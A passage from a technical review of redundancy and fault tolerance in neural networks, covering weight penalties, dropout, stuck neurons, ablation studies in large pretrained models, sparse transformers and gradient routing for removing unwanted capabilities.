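$$K \times (\text{working neurons}) \times (\text{largest weight}),$$

where $K$ is the steepest slope of the activation function. For a standard sigmoid, $K$ is ¼. If a layer has 100 working neurons and a largest incoming weight of 0.05, the factor is 1.25, so the possible error roughly triples over five such layers. With a largest weight of 0.02, the factor is 0.5 and the error shrinks to about 3% of its size. Small weights therefore matter more the deeper the network is.

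The guarantee does not apply directly to ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit on its output, and halving its outgoing weights while doubling its incoming weights does not change the damage its loss would cause. In a ReLU network, the largest contribution a neuron can make is a better guide to this damage than its largest outgoing weight.

### Neurons that fail by sending the wrong value

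A damaged neuron can get stuck at a wrong output, which can cause a much larger error than losing the neuron entirely. If a neuron's output ranges from −1 to 1 and should currently be 1, losing it reduces the output to 0, an error of 1, while getting stuck at −1 causes an error of 2. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, studied this problem in networks built from analogue circuits, where a fault can fix a neuron's output at one of the power supply voltages. They investigated using many more hidden neurons and limiting how much each can contribute. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui proved that some limit is essential, because a single neuron that can send any value can ruin the output of any network.

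Stuck neurons also raise the number of copies a network needs. Phatak and Koren (1995), in *Complete and partial fault tolerance of feedforward neural nets*, made networks more tolerant by replicating their hidden neurons. Each later neuron already computes a weighted sum, so it can combine the replicas without extra components. They derived a lower bound on the redundancy needed to survive every possible single fault, and found that this takes at least three copies.

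Two copies of a neuron may not be enough to protect against a fault. If a neuron outputs 1 or −1, the correct output is 1, and one copy is stuck at −1, then two copies add up to 0 and give the next neuron no information. Three copies, with one stuck, add up to 1, which has the right sign. If the faulty copy output 0 instead, two copies would be enough.

According to the splitting test, an L2 penalty on both layers of a ReLU network would not affect such replicas, while an L1 penalty would favour removing them.

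Large image classifiers can also be fragile in this way. Wu, Wang and Grama (2024), in *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning*, cite experiments in which a few critical outputs stuck at fixed values made ResNet-18 useless. A network with many spare neurons can still depend on a few signals that have no backup.

### Do smaller weights help against noise?

Weight penalties might still help against noise, even if concentrating function makes a network more vulnerable to targeted removal. The answer depends on where the noise enters. Suppose that $n$ neurons each output 1 and have an outgoing weight of $1/n$, so the total is always 1. If the noise at each place has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent between neurons, the standard deviation at the output is:

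| Source of noise | General formula | 20 neurons | 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's output | $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$ | $0.22\sigma$ | $0.07\sigma$ |
| Each outgoing weight, in proportion to its size | $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2h_i^2}$ | $0.22\sigma$ | $0.07\sigma$ |
| Each outgoing weight, by a fixed amount | $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$ | $4.5\sigma$ | $14\sigma$ |

In the first row, the noise depends on the sum of the squared outgoing weights, which an L2 penalty limits. Smaller weights help only if the signal stays the same size, because halving every outgoing weight halves both the signal and the noise. Concentrating the function in fewer neurons increases the noise because less of it averages out, but cancellation between large weights increases it more. With the same noise in each neuron, the pair of duplicates with weights of 50 and −49 would produce output noise of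 about $70\sigma$, so a penalised network that uses 20 neurons could easily be less noisy than an unpenalised one that uses 200.

The third row shows the opposite pattern. Noise of a fixed size in a weight does more damage when the neuron is more active, and making the weight smaller doesn't reduce that damage. Each additional active neuron increases the damage because it adds another noisy weight.

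Redundancy doesn't protect against noise in the input, because the noise reaches every copy of a neuron at once and averaging the copies doesn't reduce it. The effect of the noise depends on how steeply the output changes with the input, which is the same for any two networks that compute the same function, whether they use one neuron or a hundred. A weight penalty can help by making the function less steep, and by shrinking the weights from inputs that carry no information, such as the corner pixels in MNIST. Otherwise, those weights would pass on any noise that later appeared in those inputs.

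So smaller weights can help against noisy inputs even in a network that would fail if someone removed its top 40 neurons.

### Dropout

Because dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, the network has to learn to cope without them. If each neuron drops out with probability $q$, the usual method multiplies the output of the survivors by $1/(1-q)$ to keep the average the same. A neuron's contribution is then 0 some of the time and larger than normal the rest of the time. Under a squared-error loss, when dropout acts on the last hidden layer, this random variation adds

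$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i \|v_i\|^2\,\overline{h_i^2}$$

to the average loss, where $\overline{h_i^2}$ is the neuron's average squared activity. Dropout therefore acts like an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights that is stronger for more active neurons.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, worked out the consequences for networks with one hidden layer and no ReLU. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and of equal size, which makes a neuron's average squared activity equal to $\|w_i\|^2$. The extra term becomes

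$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i \|w_i\|^2\|v_i\|^2.$$

For each neuron, dropout adds a penalty proportional to $s^2$, where the neuron's strength $s$ is the product of its incoming and outgoing lengths. This is the case $p = 2$ in the splitting rule. With $q = 0.2$, one neuron of strength 4 adds 4 to the loss, while four copies of strength 1 add 1 in total. Dropout therefore favours splitting a neuron into copies, unlike L1 or L2 on both layers.

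Mianjy and colleagues proved that the lowest penalised loss occurs only when every hidden neuron has the same strength. When they trained linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden neurons, the differences in strength between neurons shrank steadily towards zero, and shrank faster with more dropout.

In the same linear networks, dropout spreads the function equally over neurons, but it also favours functions that use few directions of activation space, much as L2 does. It can do both because rotating the hidden activity can share a few strong directions among all the neurons, so an equal spread over neurons does not mean that the network learned more features.

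ReLU blocks such rotations, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But copying a neuron still lowers the dropout term, which suggests how a wide ReLU layer could respond. Suppose the layer must represent two features, with strengths of 3 and 1 and equal typical activity. If each feature's strength is split evenly among its copies, the sum of the copies' squared strengths is lowest when the number of copies is proportional to the feature's strength. A layer of 200 neurons would then use 150 copies of the first feature and 50 of the second, and every neuron would contribute equally.

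Actual networks may not behave this way. Copies are perfectly correlated, but *An ETF view of Dropout regularization* (2018) describes work based on the observation that dropout makes features less correlated. The paper cautions that the connection is not fully established. In AlexNet experiments by Casper and colleagues, dropout also had only a modest effect on how fast surplus neurons grew with width.

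Dropout prepares a network for random losses, but it differs from real damage in two ways that matter. It boosts the surviving neurons to compensate for the missing ones, whereas damage that removes 20% of neurons at random lowers the signal by 20% on average unless someone corrects it. Dropout also almost never removes exactly the neurons an attacker would choose.

### Weight decay and training with faults

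Like dropout, weight decay penalises large outgoing weights, but it ignores how active each neuron is. It also penalises incoming weights, which removes the benefit of splitting a ReLU neuron into copies. Weight decay chosen for accuracy may also be far too weak to protect against faults. For neurons with an average squared activity of 1 and a 20% chance of failure, the penalty on outgoing weights would need a strength of 0.25. Doimo and colleagues used 0.0005 on CIFAR-10. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two numbers belong to different loss functions.

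Training on simulated faults avoids some of this guesswork. *Towards an objective function based framework for fault tolerant learning* (Sum, 2007) contrasts conventional learning theory, which focuses on training a fault-free network, with fault-tolerant learning, which trains a network to withstand the faults its designers anticipate. At each training step, the designer simulates a fault, such as a dead neuron, a stuck neuron or a noisy weight, and updates the weights to reduce the faulty network's error. Dropout is a special case in which the faults are dead neurons and the outputs of the remaining neurons are scaled up.

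Wu and colleagues showed that learning to cope with random faults doesn't take far more training data than ordinary learning. They studied models that give yes-or-no answers and counted how many examples a learner needs to get close to the most fault-tolerant model available. For random faults, the standard guarantee for ordinary learning still holds, and the learner can achieve it by minimising the average error over the faults.

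Faults chosen by an attacker can be much harder to learn from. Wu and colleagues constructed a very simple class of models for which the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of faults the attacker can choose from. That would be impractical for neuron removal in general, since there are about $2 \times 10^{42}$ ways to choose 40 neurons from 200. But for networks of on/off neurons in which the attacker deletes connections, they found that the number of examples needed grows only as a polynomial in the size of the network, even though the number of possible deletions grows exponentially.

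These results concern the amount of data, so they leave two practical problems open. The most fault-tolerant network of a given size may still tolerate little damage. Finding the worst set of neurons to remove at each training step could also take too much computation to be practical, even with enough data.

### Penalties that make neighbouring neurons similar

A more direct way to create near-copies is to penalise differences between neurons. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, tested this with topographic networks, which arrange neurons on a grid and encourage neighbours to be alike, as they often are in the brain. They used a grid of 121 neurons in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier. A weight similarity penalty made neighbours' incoming weights more alike, and an activity similarity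 penalty made their responses to images more correlated.

The published version, *Beyond topography* (2026), reports results for ten networks at each of six penalty strengths on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, plus ten controls per dataset without a topographic penalty. Truong and Hasson added random noise to the outgoing weights of the grid and measured the fall in accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell by up to 5% with weight similarity and up to 20% with activity similarity. Networks with weight similarity also withstood the noise better than the controls on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, strong topographic penalties lowered accuracy by up to 2% when no noise was added.

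They then added a grid of 256 neurons to a larger classifier, ResNet34, and trained it on photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy without noise was about 89% in every condition. Weight similarity again protected against noise in the outgoing weights, while activity similarity did not.

That failure occurred even though activity similarity produced by far the most correlated neurons. Truong and Hasson measured the effective dimensionality of the grid's activity, roughly the number of directions in which it varies. It was 53 in the controls and about 1 with activity similarity, so the neurons seemed almost perfect copies of one another. But when the researchers rescaled the activity for each image to the same overall size, the figure rose to between 44 and 49. The neurons' activity rose and fell together, but smaller differences between them still carried different information.

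A large shared signal of this kind could make noise in the weights more harmful. If the noise has a fixed size, its effect grows with the total activity (third row of the noise table), while the useful differences between neurons stay small. With weight similarity, the effective dimensionality was 38 or 21, depending on the penalty strength, and rescaling hardly changed it, so the neurons really did repeat more of one another's information.

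The benefit of weight similarity may have another explanation. If the penalty led the network to use larger outgoing weights, noise of a fixed size would be smaller relative to those weights, and the network would look more robust even if redundancy contributed nothing. Measuring the noise relative to each network's weights would distinguish the two explanations.

The results differed for noisy images. In the small networks, activity similarity tended to protect best. In ResNet34, topographic penalties helped against several kinds of image noise, but the controls did best in four of five tests with random black and white pixels. All of these networks, including the controls, used dropout, so any benefit was in addition to whatever protection dropout provided.

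Truong and Hasson tested noise, not the removal of neurons, but they cite earlier topographic networks that withstood pruning better than ordinary ones. Having near-copies of a neuron should help if neurons fail independently. It would help much less if a chip stored neighbouring neurons side by side and one fault destroyed a whole patch of the grid, because a neuron's closest substitutes would fail with it.

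## How does this look in large pretrained models?

Large pretrained models can work without many of their parts, but a few are essential. One language model still solved most of its usual maths problems after losing more than a quarter of its main components, while setting a single weight to zero can make other models almost useless. Much less is known about whether weight penalties cause this pattern. The pattern matters for safety because developers may want to remove a dangerous capability from a model, and the capability can survive if the model has spare copies of it.

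### Removing experts from Mixtral

Mixtral 8x7B is a language model with 32 layers, each containing eight blocks of neurons called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router in every layer picks two of the eight experts. Dixit and colleagues estimated the Shapley values of all 256 experts on nine simple tasks, such as adding seven-digit numbers, recognising French and naming capital cities. They then removed experts based on how much each contributed to arithmetic, and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The intact model solved about 65% of them.

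| Experts removed | Change in accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| The least useful one | Slight rise |
| The 5 least useful | Falls by 4% on average |
| The 70 least useful | Falls by 14% |
| One of the most useful | Falls by about as much as without the 70 least useful |
| The 40 most useful | Falls to zero |

Dixit and colleagues do not say whether the 14% is in percentage points, so the model without 70 experts solved either about 51% or about 56% of the problems.

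They suggest that the 70 experts may be redundant. But an expert can also score low because the router rarely picks it for arithmetic, which makes it idle rather than a backup. Another weakness of the ranking is that word problems require reading as well as arithmetic. An expert that does nothing for long addition may help the model understand the question, which could be why removing only five experts lowered accuracy. The study also didn't remove 40 random experts as a control, so we don't know how much of the collapse without the top 40 came from losing those particular experts.

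One early layer showed the contrast more clearly. Removing seven of its eight experts did not significantly lower performance on the nine simple tasks. Removing the eighth lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, so the other seven could not fully replace it.

### Six neurons that cover for one another

Experts are very large components, each with thousands of neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for much smaller groups in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million texts, they estimated how much each neuron influenced the model's preferred next token, by multiplying the neuron's activation $h$ by a gradient:

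$$a = \left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h}\,\right|,$$

where $p$ is the probability of that token. They then linked neurons that were among the five most influential in their layers on the same texts more often than chance would predict. A clustering algorithm divided the linked neurons into groups, which they called communities.

They tested each community with two opposite ablations on new texts. The first set the community's neurons to zero, which should change the model's prediction. The second kept those neurons but set almost all the others in the same layers to zero, which should preserve the prediction. They measured the change in predicted probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same and grows as the difference increases.

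One community consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, and makes the model favour words starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Those layers have 86,016 neurons in total, but when Shilov and colleagues kept only the six, plus four others that are influential on many kinds of text, the median was 0.053.

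They then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 texts, with the other neurons in those layers still switched off:

| Neurons missing from the community | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one particular other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a particular third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron alone can reduce the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But removing it does almost no harm, because two of the others can reduce the divergence to about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace one another.

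The function is therefore both localised, because it depends on six neurons out of 86,016, and redundant, because it still works when any one of them is removed. This combination was proposed earlier to reconcile the findings on penalties and copies. This result doesn't confirm that explanation, because the six neurons are in different layers and nobody varied the weight penalty.

Other communities are less robust to the loss of a neuron. One community of seven neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in a text, such as a file name. Removing one particular neuron from it raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

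These examples may not be typical of the whole model. Communities of up to 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The model's processing of the remaining texts could depend on more widely distributed functions, or on small groups of neurons that the search missed.

### Does less damage than expected mean redundancy?

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports redundancy in Geneformer, a model that learns from gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into features, then ablated related features separately and together. For each ablation, he measured how much the features in a later layer changed across 200 cells.

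Ablating two features together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For three features the ratio was 0.59, based on eight triplets. If each feature had an effect of 1 alone, ablating two together would have an effect of 1.48, and ablating three 1.77. Only 0.14% of the effects on later features exceeded the sum of the separate effects.

These ratios are the opposite of what backups should produce, although Kendiukhov interprets them as evidence of massive redundancy. In the cat detector where either neuron suffices, removing both does more damage than the two separate removals added up, whereas in the detector that needs both neurons, removing both does only half as much damage as its two separate removals added up. The six-neuron community in Llama fits the first pattern, since removing any one neuron raised the KL divergence by about 0.01 at most and removing all six raised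 it by 4.5.

Geneformer's features could depend on one another, as the neurons in the second cat detector do. They could also carry partly overlapping information, or the first ablation could push a later feature close to its minimum, leaving little for the next ablation to change. The ratios show that the features' effects overlap, but not that the model can lose some of them without performing worse.

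In the same experiments, 72 of the 4,065 features in one layer (1.8%) were hubs, each with more than 1,000 significant effects on later features, compared with an average of 343. Kendiukhov suggests that the model may be fragile to losing these hubs but robust to losing the many less connected features. Counting connections cannot establish this, because a hub's many effects could be too small to matter much to the model's output.

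### Random subsets of pretrained image models

Research on image models had already found that a small random part of a layer can hold much of its useful information. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) randomly picked 20% of the neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 classifier pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a simple classifier trained on those neurons came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on the whole layer. Different random subsets performed about equally well, so the information was spread throughout the layer, a property they called diffused redundancy.

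The number of neurons the classifier needed depended on the task. Nanda and colleagues could discard 90% of the neurons for CIFAR-10 while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy, but only 20% for a dataset with 102 kinds of flower. The redundancy also declined when they narrowed the layer and retrained the model, in line with the effects of width that Doimo and colleagues found.

Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for every subset of neurons, so their test measures the information in each subset, not the network's resistance to damage. A damaged network would have to use its old outgoing weights. Doimo and colleagues could not reconstruct the last layer of a widened ResNet50 from half of its 8,192 neurons. The two results appear contrary but are compatible, because a subset can lack much of a layer's information and still have enough to tell ten kinds of object apart.

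### Later layers can compensate

Removing part of a language model can also change what the remaining parts do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer changed its output to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so compensation can develop without parts of the model being randomly disabled during training.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation after ablating single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was incomplete on average, but it varied a lot from text to text and sometimes exceeded the loss. The paper identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

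LayerNorm rescales the model's activity to a standard size before the final prediction, so removing an attention head can increase the influence of the rest of the model. Suppose a head contributes 3 units of activity in one direction, and the rest of the model contributes 4 units at right angles to it. The total length is 5, so rescaling it to 1 turns the 4 units into 0.8. Without the head, the total length is 4, and the same 4 units become 1. The rest of the model now has 25% more influence, although nothing in it has changed.

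In the other mechanism, later neurons normally cancel part of an earlier component's output. If a head adds 2 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.5, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 1.5 instead of 2.

Neither mechanism requires a spare copy of the head, so a small drop after ablation can mean that other parts hold the same information, or only that the model's other computations have reduced the effect of the ablation. Compensation could explain some of the six-neuron community's tolerance to ablation, because its later neurons can respond when an earlier one is missing. The strongest neuron is in the last of the six layers, so no later neuron in the community can compensate for it, although layers after the community could.

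### Single weights that disable a model

Some language models depend heavily on individual weights. Yu and colleagues found these weights by tracing unusually large activations back to their source, and called them Super Weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) took five models and set to zero the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, and all five models became drastically worse at predicting text.

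In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so the damaged model did about as badly as if choosing evenly among 42,000 tokens instead of about ten. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell much less, from 73.3% to 60.5%, probably because ranking four fixed answers is easier than predicting ordinary text. The smaller OLMo-1B scored 27% on the same test, no better than chance.

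The critical positions seem to be a lasting property of the model. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activations in all 1,000 texts that Subramanian and colleagues tried.

Subramanian and colleagues zeroed weights in five other models, found no measurable effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But in those models they chose weights by size instead of tracing large activations. Their result shows that a large weight isn't always critical, but the five models could still have critical weights among those not tested.

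A model with critical weights can also have a lot of spare capacity. Subramanian and colleagues cite work by Jaiswal and colleagues in which pretrained language models could lose 30% to 50% of their weights without retraining. That method removes the smallest weights first, so it would tend to spare Super Weights, which are large. Random damage would usually miss them too, so a test with random failures could make such a model look much safer than it is.

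### What does weight decay do in language models?

The evidence on weight decay comes mainly from toy models designed to resemble one aspect of language models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a small network to compress 1,000 features into 10 to 100 numbers and reconstruct them. As in real language, some features were much more common than others. The network had too few dimensions to give every feature its own direction, so it could either drop the rare features or represent features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

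Weight decay controlled how many features the network represented. With strong decay, it represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, so a network with 50 dimensions would represent about 50 of the 1,000 features. With weak decay, it represented nearly all of them, but they interfered with one another. To get the strongest superposition, Liu and colleagues replaced decay with a rule that pulls each feature's weight vector towards a length of 1.

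The earlier splitting rule suggests why decay removes features here. The network uses the same weights $W_i$ to compress feature $i$ and to reconstruct it, so it transmits the feature with strength $\|W_i\|^2$. An L2 penalty on these weights is proportional to that strength, which is the case $p = 1$, where the penalty removes any feature whose benefit is too small. The match is only approximate, because Liu and colleagues used a modified AdamW, which does not apply an exact L2 penalty.

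Liu and colleagues also examined four families of published language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model has a list of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and these lists overlapped about as much as strong superposition predicts. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell roughly in inverse proportion to width, as it did in the toy model. They expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models too, but did not test this by retraining any with different amounts of decay.

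If Liu and colleagues are right about superposition, extra width in a language model may mostly reduce interference between features rather than add copies of them. But copies could produce a similar curve of loss against width. They mention an earlier theory in which loss falls in inverse proportion to width because many parts do the same task with independent noise, though they point out that it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs. The curve alone therefore can't show whether the added neurons carry new features or repeat old ones.

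None of these results comes from a controlled comparison of L1, L2 and width in a large language model. The published models differ in training data and settings as well as width, and the toy model experiment tested only weight decay. Testing whether the MNIST results carry over would require training the same language model at several widths with L1, L2 and no penalty, then measuring its active neurons and their backups.

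### Limiting the number of non-zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested a stricter constraint than L1 or L2 in language models. They limited the number of non-zero weights, known as L0. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models.

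This limit discourages copying neurons but, unlike L1 and L2, doesn't shrink the weights that remain. A neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight uses two non-zero weights, so $k$ copies use $2k$. Copying therefore multiplies the count by $k$, whereas it multiplies an L1 penalty on both layers by $\sqrt{k}$. This is the extreme case $p = 0$ of the splitting rule.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform it with every other part held at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings had nine connections. Removing a circuit's parts severely damaged performance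 on its task, so the rest of the model did not contain an adequate backup.

The constraint did not remove every duplicate. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, three channels all detected an opening bracket. Gao and colleagues sometimes merged apparently redundant parts by hand to simplify a circuit.

Gao and colleagues widened their models while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed, so width had a different effect than in the MNIST experiment. The wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Their neurons had fewer connections on average, and there were more possible positions for each connection.

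The results apply to small models. Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because many neurons died during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists the computation required as a limitation, along with the difficulty of keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

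Later work suggests that the surviving weights are also easier to understand individually. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), an automated method found explanations for up to 20–30% of the non-zero weights with a large effect on the loss, compared with at most 3% in ordinary models.

### Removing a capability from a trained model

Developers may want to delete a capability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, without damaging the rest of the model. Redundancy makes this harder, because any copy they miss can preserve the capability. If only a weak copy remains, the model could appear to have lost the capability, but a little further training could strengthen that copy.

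Testing neurons one at a time won't find every copy, because ablating a neuron can do no harm even if the network uses it. Each of the six neurons in the "an" community would look dispensable in such a test, though the group is essential. Shared parts cause the opposite problem, because deleting a hub or a critical weight would remove the capability being tested along with much else.

A stricter test is to train the edited model briefly on examples of the deleted capability and see how much of it returns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Lo and colleagues in which language models quickly relearned concepts after researchers pruned the relevant neurons. *Gradient Routing* suggests that this may be partly because it is hard to find exactly the right part of a network after training.

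### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues avoid this search by deciding during training where the model will learn a capability. Their method, gradient routing, lets chosen examples update only chosen parts of the network. The network computes its output as usual, but a mask $m$ controls which gradients pass back through a neuron's activation $h$:

$$h' = m\,h + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(h).$$

The function $\mathrm{stop}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but blocks the gradient. The output $h'$ therefore always equals $h$, while the gradient passes through fully when $m = 1$ and not at all when $m = 0$.

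They first tried the method on a network that compresses MNIST digits into 32 numbers. They sent the gradients from digits 0 to 4 through one half of these numbers, and those from digits 5 to 9 through the other. They also added an L1 penalty on the 32 numbers, not on the weights. Routing alone might not have separated the digits, because features learned from one set were good enough to reconstruct the other. The penalty encourages the network to leave a half inactive when a digit doesn't need it. After training, a new network given only the half for digits 5 to 9 could reconstruct those digits, but produced nearly the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4.

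For language models, Cloud and colleagues add neurons, route the unwanted material to those neurons during training, and then delete them. A short round of training on other text repairs some of the side effects. They tested this on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. The main alternative was data filtering, which leaves those stories out of the training data.

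When every forest story had a label, the model trained on filtered data was the most resistant to relearning from 64 stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better, because filtering leaves the unlabelled stories in the training data and the model learns from them. Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to what they call absorption. The extra neurons learn features from the labelled stories that also help predict the unlabelled ones. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so training puts less pressure on it to learn the same features.

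A comparison with another design supports this explanation. That design had separate blocks of neurons for forest stories and other stories, and only one block in each layer was active at a time. When some forest stories were unlabelled, the block for other stories also learned from them, so the capability remained after the researchers deleted the forest block.

Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with 700 million parameters, routing 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on the biology texts they wanted the model to forget (by 1.69). They then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and tried to restore the lost knowledge with 20 steps on two biology examples. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.182 higher on the biology texts than before the deletion, but only 0.032 higher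 on ordinary text.

Perplexity rose by about 20% and 3% respectively. The difference remained when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the method affected more than those tokens. But a 20% increase doesn't show that the model lost the capability, and someone trying to restore it could use many more than two examples.

Gradient routing also has drawbacks. In the story experiments, performance on the remaining stories worsened in proportion to the amount of material routed. The results depend heavily on which examples the developer routes, where they go and how strong the masks are. And because the method works during training, applying it to a finished model means training that model again.

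Selective Gradient Masking, a later version of gradient routing, assigns unwanted knowledge to particular parameters during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested it by removing one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method achieved a better balance between removing the target and keeping other abilities than data filtering or earlier versions of gradient routing. In the bilingual test, the rest of the network learned little of the unwanted language from unlabelled examples, and the removal withstood deliberate attempts to reverse it by further training. The method makes training less efficient, so its developers recommend it for cases where reliable removal is worth the extra computation.
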